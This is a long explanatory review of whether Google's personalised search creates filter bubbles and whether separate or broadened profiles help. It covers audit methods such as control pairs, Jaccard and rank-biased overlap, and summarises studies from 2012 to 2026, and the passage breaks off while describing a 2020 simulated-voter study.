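# Filter bubbles and serendipity in personalised web search: whether several profiles or a broader one help

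## What the filter bubble claim says and how search is personalised

A personalised search engine chooses or orders results partly by the user's profile, in addition to the words of the query. The profile is the record of searches, clicks, visits, location and settings from which the engine infers the user's interests. Critics argue that personalisation traps people in a filter bubble, a narrowed range of information, and deprives them of serendipity, which is finding something both unexpected and valuable. A user who wants to get out might search through several profiles or deliberately broaden the history behind one. People also narrow their own reading by typing similar queries or returning to favourite sites, but "filter bubble" refers only to the narrowing that personalisation causes.

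### Pariser's claim and its four parts

Eli Pariser, an American activist with the campaign group MoveOn.org, coined the term "filter bubble" in 2010 and popularised it in 2011 with a TED talk and a book. In The Marginalian's interview *The Filter Bubble* (2011), published the day the book came out, he traced the idea to a Google blog post announcing that search was now personalised for everyone. He had assumed that everyone got the same results, but when he and a friend tried the same search, the two pages were "almost entirely different".

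The book opens with a similar trial, quoted in Bruns's *Filter bubble* (2019). In the spring of 2010, while the Deepwater Horizon well was leaking oil into the Gulf of Mexico, Pariser asked two friends to search for "BP". One saw investment information and the other saw news. One first page had links about the spill, while the other had nothing about it except an advertisement from BP. In a New York Times article of May 2011, excerpted in Who Built America?'s *The Filter Bubble*, Pariser used the query "Egypt" and wrote that two people may get different results "based on their past clicks".

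The worry predates Pariser. In 1995 Nicholas Negroponte imagined the "Daily Me", a newspaper made for a single reader, and thought it an attractive prospect. In 2001 Cass Sunstein warned of "echo chambers" in which people hear mostly from those who agree with them. Pariser added that software now did the selecting, mostly out of the reader's sight.

He put several complaints under the one name. Albert, Leysen and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble?*, collect passages from the book in which the bubble indoctrinates people with their own ideas, amplifies confirmation bias, favours gossip, and leaves "less room for the chance encounters that bring insight and learning". For testing, the claim divides into four parts:

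1. Users who type the same query get different results.
2. The differences follow the users' interests or views.
3. Each user sees a narrower range of topics, sources or viewpoints as a result.
4. The narrower range changes what the user knows or believes.

The "BP" story supports only the first part of the claim. It fits poorly with the second, because Pariser described both friends as educated, left-leaning women living in the Northeast. If results followed political views, theirs should have matched. One of them may have read more financial news, or they may have searched at different hours, but the story doesn't provide enough information to tell. *What did you see?* (Krafft, Gamer and Zweig, 2018) mentions a contrary anecdote, a 2011 test in which the journalist Jacob Weisberg had five people run searches and found their results very similar.

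The third part doesn't follow from the second either. Suppose a musician and an angler both search for "bass", and the musician gets results about guitars while the angler gets results about fish. Each page covers fewer meanings of the word than the baseline results, which a user with no history would get for the same query at the same time and place. But the musician's page might draw on more sources, or more conflicting opinions, than the baseline page. *Change Your Perspective, Widen Your Worldview!* (2025) quotes a measurable definition from Michiels and colleagues, in which a technological filter bubble is a fall over time in the diversity of a user's recommendations, in any dimension of diversity. This definition is easy to satisfy, because a page that lost topics but gained sources would count.

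The fourth part concerns people, so comparing result pages cannot establish it. Krafft and colleagues similarly divide Pariser's theory into four mechanisms: personalisation, low overlap between what different groups see, politically charged content, and isolation from other sources of information. Someone who gets one-sided search results but also reads a newspaper is not isolated. Krafft and colleagues also treat the degree of personalisation as essential, because politically relevant bubbles do not form where it is low.

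Much of the research has treated these things as one. Albert and colleagues coded 40 empirical studies, mostly of recommender systems, and found three different phenomena under the one label. These are, roughly, narrowing in what a system shows (which they call the algorithmic exposure bubble), in what users do (the user-behaviour-narrowing bubble) and in what users come to prefer (the preference-reinforcement bubble). A study that finds no bubble of one kind does not rule out the other two.

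### From a browsing history to a re-ranked page

Personalisation starts with a record. For a signed-in user who leaves the setting on, Google's *Find & manage Search Services History*, a help page current in 2026, lists queries, results viewed, places looked up in Maps, articles read in Google News, advertisements clicked, and the device, language and approximate location behind each action. From such a record the engine builds a profile, and with the profile it adjusts the order of results. A simple model of the adjustment is:

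score = relevance to the query + weight × fit with the profile

With the weight at zero, every user gets the baseline results. With a positive weight, a result that fits the user's profile better ranks above a more relevant one if its advantage in fit, multiplied by the weight, exceeds its disadvantage in relevance. For example, if result A scores 0.3 higher than result B on relevance, and B scores 0.5 higher than A on fit, B ranks above A once the weight exceeds 0.6.

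The gap in relevance between results depends on the query. "Ajax" can mean a web programming technique, a Dutch football club or a cleaning product, and good pages about all three will be almost equally relevant, so a small weight on the user's profile is enough to reorder them. A profile has much less scope to reorder the results for "London weather forecast".

Google does not publish its personalisation formula, but *Personalizing Web Search using Long Term Browsing History* (Matthijs and Radlinski, 2011) describes each step of one. Fifty volunteers installed a browser add-on that recorded the pages they visited over three months in 2010, about 530,000 visits in all. The software then built a profile of each volunteer from weighted terms, the addresses visited with the number of visits to each, and past queries with the results clicked.

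The version that performed best took its terms from page titles, keyword tags and noun phrases. It gave a term more weight the more often it appeared in the person's history, and less weight the more common it was on the web, so "Mallorca" counted for far more than "the". When the volunteers later saw their own term lists, most were stunned at how well the words described them.

For each new query the software fetched Google's first 50 results and compared the words of each snippet (the title and short summary on the results page) with the profile. It then corrected the snippet's score twice:

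final score = snippet score × 1 / (1 + log of Google's rank) × (1 + 10 × number of earlier visits)

This scheme multiplies its factors where the simple model adds them, but the parts play the same roles. Google's rank stands in for relevance, and the other two factors measure fit. The last factor is large. If two snippets have equal, positive scores and the logarithms are natural, a page at rank 50 that the user has visited once has more than twice the score of an unvisited page at rank 1. The scheme's largest boost therefore goes to pages the user already knows. Krafft and colleagues would not count such pages towards a filter bubble, because the user chose them earlier. Someone hoping to discover new pages could object that every familiar page that rises pushes an unfamiliar one down.

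Matthijs and Radlinski first tested the method with six volunteers, who each judged all 50 results for 12 queries, shown in random order. The best personalised ranking scored 14% better than Google's on a standard measure of ranking quality. All six volunteers said they had found useful websites they had not known about, which suggests that much of interest lies below the results people normally look at. In a second test, 41 volunteers used the system for their everyday searches for two months. The software merged the personalised ranking with Google's and counted which of the two supplied the results that people clicked. Excluding ties, the best version won 60.5% of these comparisons.

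In the same test, the best version left the result that the user clicked at the same rank for 68% of queries, raised it for 24% and lowered it for 8%. Most of the reordering took place below rank 10, where few people look. Personalisation can thus improve a ranking noticeably while leaving most of the first page unchanged. The experiment measured only relevance, so it is unknown whether the pages became more or less varied.

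### History, session, location and language

Four kinds of information about the user can alter results, each in a different way. The first is long-term history. Google's *Some thoughts on personalization* (2011), a post by the engineer Amit Singhal, describes two uses for it: "pattern", the sites a person generally visits for a given topic, and "preference", the topics the person tends to care about. An apple farmer who often reads about orchards would be more likely to see results about fruit than about computers.

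A search engine can also personalise results using only the current session, which is much shorter than a long search history. Someone who searches for "travel" and then for "Spain" may get results about holidays in Spain. Session data are sparse, as Matthijs and Radlinski point out, and cannot affect the session's first query.

Location and language apply to whole groups of people. Krafft and colleagues call selecting results for everyone in an area regionalisation, but they would count a selection that differed between neighbouring households as personalisation. Two accounts on the same laptop share a location and usually a language, so adding a second account changes neither unless the user changes the settings.

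Google has defined "personalisation" in different ways. Singhal's post treated location, language and the previous query as ordinary context rather than personalisation. In 2018, Google told the broadcaster CNBC that the little personalisation it used was limited to the user's location and the immediate context of a prior search, according to Search Engine Land's *Google admits it's using very limited personalization in search results*. By then, it was counting both as personalisation. Anyone reading a claim that Google personalises "little" therefore has to check which of the four kinds it covers. Even with personalised recommendations switched off, Google's search services still use location, language, device type and recent searches, according to Google's *Manage Personalized Recommendations in Search services*.

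### Google's personalised search since 2004

Google put a first version of personalised search on Google Labs, its site for experiments, at the end of March 2004, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Gets Really Personal with Personal Search* (2005). On 28 June 2005, Google (2005) announced a new version that used account holders' past searches to order their results, giving the query "bass" as an example. The service left Google Labs that November. In February 2007, Google (2007) called the effect "subtle" and told users who disliked it to sign out.

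In December 2009 Google began to personalise results for everyone, a change that startled Pariser. Signing out no longer prevented personalisation, because for signed-out users Google relied on up to 180 days of searches and clicks tied to a cookie, a small identifying file in the browser. eWeek reported that users now had to opt out, where previously they had opted in. Danny Sullivan, then a journalist covering search, explained in a passage reproduced in *Personalized search for all at Google* (2009) that if a person often clicks on Amazon's links, Google ranks Amazon higher for that person.

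Google's later statements play down the effect. Singhal wrote in 2011 that the company was not confident enough to say that a user was interested in the New York Times and not the Wall Street Journal, and that it ran algorithms specifically to promote variety on the page. By 2018 Sullivan was Google's public liaison for search. In a thread that December, which Search Engine Roundtable reproduced, he called it a myth that different people get significantly different results for the same query, and wrote that Google did not personalise search results by demographic profiles.

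A fuller version of the argument became public through the US government's antitrust case against Google, in an exhibit containing emails between colleagues and a draft blog post from late 2018 (Gomes and Sullivan, 2023). According to the draft, personalisation rarely changes rankings and never affects the "Top Stories" box, and the query is "by far the most powerful signal" of relevance. The draft was public relations material, and Sullivan wrote in the emails that he hoped the post would shift attention from negatives such as the filter bubble. Still, Google had given CNBC a commercial reason for limiting personalisation, which was that after much testing it had found that personalisation seldom improved results.

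This may have changed since. Search Engine Roundtable's *Are Google Search Results More Personalized?* reports that Google repeated its "rare and light" description in 2021 and began making somewhat more use of the previous query in 2023. It also includes casual observations from search consultants that signed-in and signed-out results have become less alike. In 2026 Google began replacing its old controls with two separate settings, one for saving history and one for personalised recommendations. The help page for the second lists age and gender among the account details that can affect what a user sees, which is hard to reconcile with Sullivan's 2018 statement. However, the page covers results, news feeds and AI-written answers together, so it does not establish that age or gender affects ordinary web results. Another Google help page says that personalisation can change the order of some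 results and of whole blocks, such as placing videos above web links, but that for some queries the effect is too small to see.

### Why search differs from a feed

Pariser's complaint covered both Facebook's news feed and Google's results, and Bruns observes that the debate has since moved largely to social media. A feed has no query, so the relevance term in the model drops out and the ranking depends only on the profile and factors such as recency and popularity. A search engine has to answer a query. Someone who types "BP oil spill" will get pages about the oil spill whatever their profile contains, because a page about BP's share price scores too low on relevance for the profile to make up the difference. Evidence that a video or news feed narrows over time is therefore weak evidence about search.

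A query limits the profile's influence only if it is precise. "BP", "Egypt" and "bass" each have several plausible meanings, and Matthijs and Radlinski cite earlier research that found most queries to be short and ambiguous. But a precise query also leaves less room for chance discoveries, because the user does the narrowing that the profile would otherwise do. Someone who searches for "BP share price" is unlikely to come across the oil spill.

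### Two remedies

Separate profiles are two or more accounts or browsers kept apart, each with its own history. The user runs the same query in each and reads all the pages. In the model, each account has its own measure of fit, so a result ranked low in one may rank higher in another, and the combined pages can never cover less than any one of them. The gain depends on the histories differing in ways relevant to the query and staying separate. Keeping them separate can be difficult. Google warns that when a person signs in with more than one account in the same browser, activity from one may be saved in the history of the other. In *Special issue on de‑personalisation, diversification, filter bubbles and search*, Bierig and Caton (2019) were still calling for studies that compare results across multiple user profiles.

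A broadened profile is a single profile whose history the user has deliberately extended to other topics, sources or viewpoints. Pariser recommended something similar in a 2011 interview with The Marginalian, where he urged people to vary their online routine. In the model, new searches and visits make results that used to score low fit the profile better.

The formula from Matthijs and Radlinski suggests that this would happen unevenly. One visit to a page on an unfamiliar site would raise that page sharply the next time it appeared in the results. The term weights would hardly change, because the average volunteer in their study had more than 10,000 page visits on record, and 50 new ones would make up about half a percent of the total. Broadening a profile is also more limited than adding a separate one. A history spread evenly over everything would fit every result equally well, so the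 results would be ranked by relevance alone, as they are in the baseline. A second profile with strong interests of its own could bring up pages that the baseline ranks low. Both remedies depend on how much weight the search engine gives the profile. If Google has set that weight close to zero, two accounts with quite different histories will get nearly the same results.

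## How to test whether results differ because of the profile

An outsider can look for the profile's effect by running the same query from two different profiles and comparing the results. But results can differ even between identical profiles, so the test has to measure that variation too and attribute only the difference beyond it to the profile.

Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, describe a procedure for doing this, which they first published in 2013. In outline, it has six steps:

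1. Choose queries that leave room for personalisation. A search for the name of a website has one right answer, so every profile should get it. Cover several subjects, because personalisation varies from one to another.
2. Send each query from every profile at the same moment.
3. Send them all from the same place, unless location is what the test is about.
4. Include a control pair: two profiles with identical settings and histories that do the same things at the same time.
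5. Compare the lists of results, both between the profiles under test and within the control pair.
6. Subtract the control difference from the test difference. The remainder is the estimated effect of the profile.

Nobody can duplicate a real account with years of history, so Hannák and colleagues compared each real account with a control pair of nearly new accounts. Someone testing their own account could use two fresh browsers as the control pair.

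### Why identical profiles get different results

Search engines update their indexes constantly, so a page that ranks third now may rank fifth in an hour. Sending the queries at the same moment removes most of this difference. The engines also answer queries from many data centres, whose copies of the index do not always match. Hannák and colleagues avoided this problem by directing all their traffic to one fixed address for each search engine.

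A search engine's own experiments are harder to deal with, because an outsider cannot switch them off and usually cannot tell when one is running. In an A/B test, the operator shows some users an altered page to find out whether they click on it more. The control pair at least shows how much difference these tests make.

Location can affect results even when a tester thinks it is under control. Hannák and colleagues rented 22 machines in one Amazon data centre in Virginia and found that nine of them received results with British links, apparently because Google placed those nine in the United Kingdom. The team stopped using the machines and instead sent the queries for each experiment from a block of neighbouring internet addresses.

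The last source of false differences is the carry-over effect, in which one query affects the results of the next. From a computer in Boston, the team searched for "hawaii" and then for "urban outfitters", a clothing shop. The second search returned some results about Urban Outfitters in Hawaii. To find out how long the effect lasted, the team ran pairs of queries with different waits between them and compared the second query's results with those from a browser that had run only that query. When "touring" followed "test" within ten minutes, the two sets shared only about seven results in ten, because Google had added pages about the Turing test. The effect disappeared after ten minutes, so the team waited 11 minutes between queries.

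They measured this in autumn 2012 and saw no carry-over on Bing or DuckDuckGo. In 2018 Danny Sullivan wrote, in tweets reproduced by Search Engine Roundtable, that recent searches could still influence Google's results, but not permanently. Google has reportedly made more use of the previous query since 2023, so anyone running a test now should measure the waiting time again rather than rely on the old figure.

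### Measuring the difference between two lists

The Jaccard index of two result lists is the number of results in both lists divided by the number in at least one. It is 1 when the lists contain the same results and 0 when they have none in common.

Suppose two profiles each get ten results and share eight. There are 12 different results in all, so the index is 8/12, or 0.67. The control pair shares nine of ten, which gives 9/11, or 0.82. The difference between the profiles is 1 − 0.67 = 0.33, and the difference within the control pair is 1 − 0.82 = 0.18. Subtracting the second from the first leaves 0.15, a little under half of the original difference, to attribute to the profile.

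A single query is weak evidence, since one A/B test could account for the extra result. Repeating the comparison over many queries and days makes both averages more reliable. Even then, the control pair may vary too much for the test to work. *Auditing E-Commerce Platforms for Algorithmically Curated Vaccine Misinformation* (2021) compared an Amazon account with its twin and found that their "featured" search results seldom matched, with a Jaccard index below 0.8. It concluded that it could not separate personalisation from noise in those results.

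The Jaccard index ignores order, which matters because people click mostly on the first few links. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, introduced a measure that takes order into account, called rank-biased overlap. It starts with the agreement at each depth, which is the share of results that the two lists have in common down to that rank. If the top three results of each list have one page in common, the agreement at depth 3 is 1/3. Rank-biased overlap is a weighted average of these agreements, which *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (2024) sets out in a form equivalent to this:

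rank-biased overlap = (1 − p) × (A₁ + A₂p + A₃p² + …)

Here A₁ is the agreement at depth 1, A₂ the agreement at depth 2, and so on. The tester chooses p, a number between 0 and 1. The smaller p is, the more the score depends on the first few ranks. *Digital Gatekeeping* (2025), an audit of searches about the Israel-Palestine conflict, uses p = 0.7, so the first ten results account for 99% of the score.

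The formula sums over an infinite number of ranks, so stopping at the last result on a page makes the score too low. *Don't Measure Once* (2026) gives the example of two identical lists of five results, which would score about 0.41 instead of 1 when p is 0.9. One remedy is to assume that the agreement at the last rank continues indefinitely.

With that correction and p = 0.9, two lists of ten that share eight results have a rank-biased overlap of 0.92 if they differ only in the last two places, and 0.56 if they differ only in the first two. The Jaccard index is 0.67 in both cases. The Jaccard index is the better first check for whether a profile hides pages, while rank-biased overlap is more useful for comparing the results people are likely to click on.

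Several of the studies below use a third measure, edit distance. This is the number of changes, such as insertions, deletions and swaps of neighbouring results, needed to turn one list into the other.

### What real accounts and simulated accounts showed

Hannák and colleagues ran their experiments in 2012 and 2013. They first recruited 200 Google users and 100 Bing users in the United States, paying each two dollars to run 80 searches through the researchers' server. For each user's query, the server sent the same query from two nearly new accounts, which served as controls. The researchers checked how often the user's result at each rank differed from a control's, and how often the two controls differed from each other.

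On average, the first rate was 11.7 percentage points higher than the second on Google and 15.8 points higher on Bing, which is why 11.7% of Google's results and 15.8% of Bing's are described as personalised. If two neighbouring results swap places, two ranks count as changed although both pages are still there, so these figures are not the share of pages that users were missing.

The amount of personalisation depended heavily on the query. On Google, the most personalised queries included the shop names "gap" and "home depot", but also "greece" and "human rights". On Bing, they included "job creation" and "tax cuts". Factual queries such as "what is gluten" were among the least personalised on both. The researchers read through the most personalised Google pages and found that most of the differences were due to location, such as results for shop branches near the user. Every query reached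 Google from the researchers' own IP address, so Google presumably knew the users' locations from their accounts.

The 11.7% may be too low. Users' queries had to go through Google's unencrypted site, where some personalisation was switched off, so Hannak and colleagues called their result a lower bound in the 2013 version of the paper. In a pilot test described in the 2017 version, the choice of site made less difference than ordinary noise. But that test used browsers with no history, so it could not show how much personalisation an established user would have lost.

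Real accounts differ in too many ways to show what causes the personalisation. For the second part of the study, the team created simulated accounts that differed in only one feature, and included an identical copy of one account in each experiment as a control. The accounts ran 120 queries a day, for 30 days in the extended version. The features included age, gender, browser, operating system, location and whether the user was logged in. Other accounts built up histories of searches, clicks or page visits typical of people of a certain age, income, education or ethnicity.

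Only being logged in and the location of the IP address had a measurable effect. On Google, logging in changed only the order of the results. Compared with a browser that cleared its cookies after every query, a logged-in account had results reordered in two places on average. On Bing, cookies and login affected both the order and which results appeared.

Location changed which results appeared on both Google and Bing. Results for accounts in different American states had an average Jaccard index of 0.91 on Google and 0.87 on Bing, which means that on average less than one result in a page of ten was replaced per query. Results for the same account changed about as much from one day to the next, with an index of roughly 0.9. A tester who ran one profile on Monday and the other on Tuesday could therefore mistake ordinary daily changes for an effect of the profile.

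Changes were least common at the top of the page. In the login and location experiments, the first result changed in 5% of cases on Google and 3% on Bing. Changes were most common at rank 7 on Google (33%) and rank 8 on Bing (26%). When Google put a new page first, that page had usually been second.

None of the histories made a measurable difference. In the most direct test, each of ten accounts had a favourite news site, ran 24 news searches a day and clicked on that site whenever it appeared in the top ten results. After 30 days, the favourite sites ranked no higher on average than they did for an account that never clicked.

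This surprised the researchers, who suggested that a history might affect results only briefly, through carry-over. They added that longer experiments might find more, and that their method can detect personalisation but cannot prove its absence. *Personalization of Web Search During the 2020 US Elections* (Matter, Hodler and Ladwig, 2022) ran 150 simulated voters for several months and did find that Google favoured sites the simulated voters had already visited.

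### How far apart two users have to be

*Location, Location, Location* (Kliman-Silver, Hannak and colleagues, 2015) looked more closely at location, which had caused more differences than any other feature in the earlier study. The researchers' software gave the mobile version of Google the GPS coordinates of 59 points: 22 in different states, 22 in different counties of Ohio, and 15 in voting districts of a single Ohio county, about a mile apart on average. To check that Google was relying on the coordinates, they sent queries with the same coordinates from 50 machines around the country, and 94% of the results were identical.

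The researchers ran 240 queries: 33 local ones such as "hospital" and "KFC", 87 on controversial subjects such as "gay marriage", and 120 names of politicians. They sent every query twice from each location at the same time, so each location had its own control.

For local queries, 18–34% of results varied with location, and the differences grew with distance, most sharply between the voting districts and the counties. Maps accounted for only 18–27% of the differences, so most were in ordinary links. For controversial subjects and politicians, the differences were so close to the noise that the researchers hesitated to attribute them to location. The exceptions among the politicians were common names such as "Bill Johnson", where Google may have been choosing between different people.

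Local queries were also the noisiest. Two browsers in the same place often got substantially different pages for "school" at the same moment, and the researchers could not explain why. Two friends in different towns can therefore compare results for "gay marriage" with little risk that their locations will affect the comparison, but they would learn almost nothing about their profiles from comparing results for "hospital".

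### A test without a control pair

DuckDuckGo, a search engine that competes with Google by promising not to track its users, published a test of its own in 2018. In DuckDuckGo's *Measuring the "Filter Bubble"*, the company reports on 87 volunteers in the United States who searched Google for "gun control", "immigration" and "vaccinations", in that order, at 9 pm Eastern time on 24 June. They searched first in private browsing mode while logged out, and then again in normal mode. The main results, for the 76 people on desktop computers in the case of the unique pages, were as follows:

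| Query | People with a unique page, private mode | People with a unique page, normal mode | Average edit distance, one person's two modes | Average edit distance, two people in private mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "gun control" | 68% | 59% | 1.03 | 2.89 |
| "immigration" | 57% | 63% | 1.38 | 3.28 |
| "vaccinations" | 92% | 92% | 2.23 | 4.97 |

DuckDuckGo concluded that Google was tailoring results to individuals, and that private browsing and logging out offered almost no protection. As precautions, it had everyone search at about the same time, replaced links to local sites with a placeholder, and published its data and code. The test does show that people searching for the same thing often saw different results pages, including some links that others did not get.

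The study cannot show why the pages differed. The company describes no control pair, such as two fresh browsers side by side in each volunteer's home, so we cannot tell how much the pages would have differed anyway. One person's two searches came from the same device, network and place, and probably reached the same data centre, while two people's searches shared none of these. One person's two pages would therefore be more alike than two people's even if Google ignored profiles. Counting unique pages also exaggerates the differences, because swapping two links is enough to make a page unique.

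If search histories were making people's results differ, removing the histories in private mode should have made their pages more alike, but the share of unique pages barely changed overall. DuckDuckGo's explanation is that Google recognises people in private mode by their internet addresses and browser fingerprints, the combinations of technical details that distinguish one browser from another. That is possible, but the figures would be the same if histories had little effect in either mode. A control pair would have helped to decide between these explanations.

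DuckDuckGo and Google had opposite commercial interests in the result, since people who worry about Google's profiles are potential DuckDuckGo customers. In a statement quoted in Southern's *Google Refutes DuckDuckGo's Claims of Creating a "Filter Bubble"*, a Google spokesperson said that the study wrongly attributed every difference to personalisation and had not controlled effectively for time and location. The first objection is sound. The second is only partly fair, given the precautions, although volunteers typing six searches by hand could not have run them at exactly the same times. Google's statement included no measurements. A writer for Search Engine Land repeated the three searches in both modes and saw only minor differences, but a comparison by one person cannot show how much results vary between people.

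### What private browsing removes

Private browsing is still useful in a test if the tester knows what it leaves in place. According to Google's *Browse in Incognito mode*, a help page for the Chrome browser, an Incognito window starts a separate session, and Chrome does not automatically sign the user in. When the session ends, Chrome deletes the session's cookies and its record of the sites visited. A search in a new session is therefore made without the account's history or the cookies from normal browsing, unless the user signs in.

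A private window doesn't change the user's internet address, so the search engine can still infer a location. According to the help page, websites, including Google's own, may still be able to observe what the user does. Google's older page *How Chrome Incognito keeps your browsing private* adds that Chrome does not tell websites that the user is browsing privately. A private window therefore approximates the baseline results for that location fairly well, but the results are not free of all information about the user.

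Chrome keeps Incognito cookies until the session ends, and all open Incognito windows share one session. Two Incognito windows are therefore not separate profiles, and a query in one may affect the results in the other. To start afresh, the tester has to close every Incognito window. Two different browsers, or two devices on the same network, are a safer control pair.

### AI agents as testers

Scripts can run thousands of searches, but they don't imitate people convincingly. The accounts that Hannák and colleagues created clicked according to fixed rules, and a search engine might respond differently to someone with coherent interests. In 2026 researchers are replacing the scripts with AI agents, which read what is on the screen and decide what to do. Agents can also do tasks that are hard to script. Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand (2026), in *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark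 Pattern Audits*, had an agent work through the forms that websites provide for personal data requests under a California privacy law and look for manipulative design.

The largest of these tests examined a social media feed rather than search. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days in November 2024. They wrote 14 personas, each with details such as age, home and political outlook, and gave each persona 80 accounts. OpenAI's GPT-4o read every post and chose whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

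Within each persona, all 80 accounts had the same instructions. Twenty were the baseline, and each of three other groups of 20 had one visible detail changed: the age given at registration, the gender suggested by the display name, or the location of the internet address. Like a control pair, a group of 20 identical accounts shows how much the feed varies by chance. A difference between groups counts as an effect of the changed detail only if it exceeds this variation.

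Averaged over all personas, the changes had almost no reliable effect on what X's algorithm added to the feed, but the averages hid differences between personas. Of 252 separate effects, 26 were statistically significant, about twice as many as expected by chance, and some went in opposite directions for different personas. The researchers treat the individual effects as exploratory, but statistical tests on all the personas together also indicated real differences. A search test that averages over many profiles could miss personalisation in the same way.

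The accounts were all new and the study took place just after a presidential election, so the results may not hold for established users or at other times. GPT-4o may also behave differently from the people it imitates. Morosini and colleagues argue that this difference matters less when comparing accounts with the same instructions, because any constant bias in the model cancels out. It matters more for their estimates of what the feed shows to people in general. *Verifiable User Simulation for Search and Recommendation Systems* (2026) warns that simulated behaviour can look more faithful than it is, and recommends keeping evidence that lets others check it.

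In a search test, agents would be most useful for building up realistic histories. Every account should then send the same test queries, word for word, at the same moment. If each agent wrote its own queries, differences in wording would affect the results, and the tester could no longer tell which differences in the results came from the profile.

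## How much a search history changes what Google shows

Two people who type the same political query into Google usually get most of the same results. Researchers disagree about how much of the remaining difference comes from the users' histories, and that share limits how much several profiles or a broader one can help. Most of the evidence concerns news and politics, where a filter bubble would do the most harm.

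### Results donated by real users

In a data donation, volunteers let software send researchers the results they are shown. Krafft and colleagues organised one before the German federal election of September 2017, and volunteers installed their browser add-on 4,384 times. At six fixed times a day, if the browser was open, the add-on searched Google and Google News for seven parties and nine leading politicians and sent the researchers the first page of results. They lost about a third of the links because of a fault in the Firefox version, but still had results from 1,759 users.

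For each query and time, the study compared the result lists of every pair of users. It defined the room for personalisation as the average length of a list minus the average number of links that two users shared. For Alexander Gauland, a politician of the far-right AfD, the lists had 9.06 links on average and two users shared 7.21, which left room for 1.85. The room was less than two links for most of the politicians, up to about four for the parties, and slightly more for the CSU, which stands only in Bavaria.

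These figures are upper limits on the effect of a profile because they also include differences due to time, place and chance. Each round of searches took about half an hour, the volunteers were spread across Germany and beyond, and there was no control pair. The differences shrank when the researchers kept only users in Berlin, and shrank again when they removed links to local Berlin sites. For some queries, a difference of only about half a link remained.

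The positions of the results varied more. Even within Berlin, two people who searched for a party had a different first result in 3% of comparisons and a different tenth result in 75%. One extra link near the top can raise the second figure, because it pushes every link below it down a rank. The links that two users had in common mostly appeared in the same order.

Krafft and colleagues concluded that Google had "switched off" one of the main pillars of the filter bubble theory. Their evidence is good for searches on the names of parties and politicians, but the choice of volunteers is a weak point. Many of them probably heard of the project through the news site Spiegel Online, and people with similar reading habits might get similar results even from a search engine that relied heavily on profiles. The researchers assumed that a representative sample would give much the same answer but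 did not test this.

The Australian Search Experience used the same method in 2021 and 2022. Bruns, Angus and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing Recommendation Diversity in Search Results* that nearly 1,000 volunteers donated 4.85 million sets of results over ten months. For "Scott Morrison", then prime minister, the average similarity between two users' lists in October 2021 was 0.91, on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (the same results in the same order). The similarity fell on 15 October, when reports of a press conference appeared among background pages that otherwise stayed the same. It fell again from 23 October, when Google temporarily showed fewer ordinary links.

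The Australian researchers found personalisation in only a few situations. For example, a search for "vaccine" brought up vaccination centres near the user, which is an effect of location rather than search history.

The Australian figure of 0.91 is a cosine similarity, which gives higher values than the Jaccard index for the same lists. If order is ignored, two lists of ten results that share eight have a cosine similarity of 0.8 and a Jaccard index of 0.67. The 0.91 therefore can't be compared directly with the Jaccard figures from other studies.

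Both projects used a narrow range of queries. The Australian add-on left its queries in the volunteers' own search histories, so the researchers avoided subjects such as COVID-19 conspiracy theories. Searches for a politician's name also have some obvious results, such as an official page and an encyclopaedia entry, which leave little for a profile to change.

A second phase, begun in 2024, is meant to fill this gap. People and AI together write many queries on the same topic, from "are vaccines harmful?" to "how often should I get vaccinated?". Virtual machines, each with a browsing history built to represent a particular persona, then run these queries. Bruns and colleagues did not yet have the results when they wrote their abstract for a conference in September 2025. They nevertheless called the idea that search engines put users into individual filter bubbles "thoroughly disproven", citing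 several other studies. Their own first phase cannot support so strong a conclusion, because it covered only generic queries.

### Signed-in users and private windows

A more direct test compares each person's normal results with what the same computer gets in a private window. Robertson, Lazer and Wilson (2018) did this in *Auditing the Personalization and Composition of Politically-Related Search Engine Results Pages*, with 187 people in the United States in the weeks after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017. Their browser extension ran the same queries in a normal window and an Incognito window at once, so time and location were the same for both. Each person's 105 queries consisted of 21 that the researchers chose, such as "Mike Pence" and "Russia", and four of Google's suggested completions for each.

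The researchers measured personalisation as 1 minus the rank-biased overlap of the two lists, and found it relatively low. It was 19.3% higher for people signed in to Google than for people who were not. This is a relative increase, so if the average were 0.10 for signed-out users, it would be about 0.12 for signed-in ones.

Over the whole study, the amount of personalisation did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. This is weaker evidence against political tailoring than it may seem, because the measure would be equal for two people if Google moved one person's results to the left and the other's to the right by the same amount.

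The test also lacked a second Incognito window, which would have shown how much two windows differ by chance. The comparison between signed-in and signed-out users is probably still valid, since chance should affect both groups about equally. The comparison between dates is less reliable. Measured personalisation was 37.6% higher on 20 January, the day Trump took office, than on 17 February, but two windows may differ more on a day of fast-moving news even if neither has a search history.

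Nechushtai, Zamith and Lewis (2023), in *More of the Same?*, tested a larger group in May 2019. They paid 1,598 people across the United States to sign in to Google, Google News, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter, search for "immigration", "state Republicans", "Trump" or "crime", and copy the links to the top three results.

Liberals, moderates and conservatives mostly got the same sources. When they searched Google News for "immigration", 93.8% of liberals and 85.2% of conservatives got a link to the New York Times. Region also made little difference, except that people who searched Google for "state Republicans" got their own state party's website.

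The accounts were real, signed in and had real histories, so any personalisation should have had a good chance to appear. But the test was coarse. The researchers called results highly homogeneous if three of the four most common sources were the same in every group, and they looked only at the top three ranks. Hannák and colleagues had found that changes were most common around ranks 7 and 8, which this test did not cover.

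Nechushtai and colleagues were more worried about people seeing the same results than about filter bubbles. A few national outlets, including Fox News, the New York Times and the Washington Post, received much of the exposure, while local news organisations seldom appeared near the top. If everyone gets the same narrow set of results, using a second profile does not add variety.

### The 150 simulated voters of 2020

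The best evidence that history affects Google's results comes from Matter and colleagues. They ran 150 simulated users from 22 October 2020 to 8 February 2021, which included the US presidential election and the storming of the Capitol. In each of 25 American cities, two users had Democratic habits, two had Republican habits and two had neither. Every user had a distinct browser fingerprint and a residential internet address in its city, and none signed in to a Google account.

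Each partisan user had ten favourite sites, drawn from the 100 sites most characteristic of its party's supporters on Twitter. It visited three to five of them a day and ran three to nine partisan searches, always clicking on the first ordinary result. All the users also visited popular sites. Every day, all 150 then ran the same election queries, such as "illegal ballots" and "did my vote count?", which the researchers took from Google's lists of trending searches.

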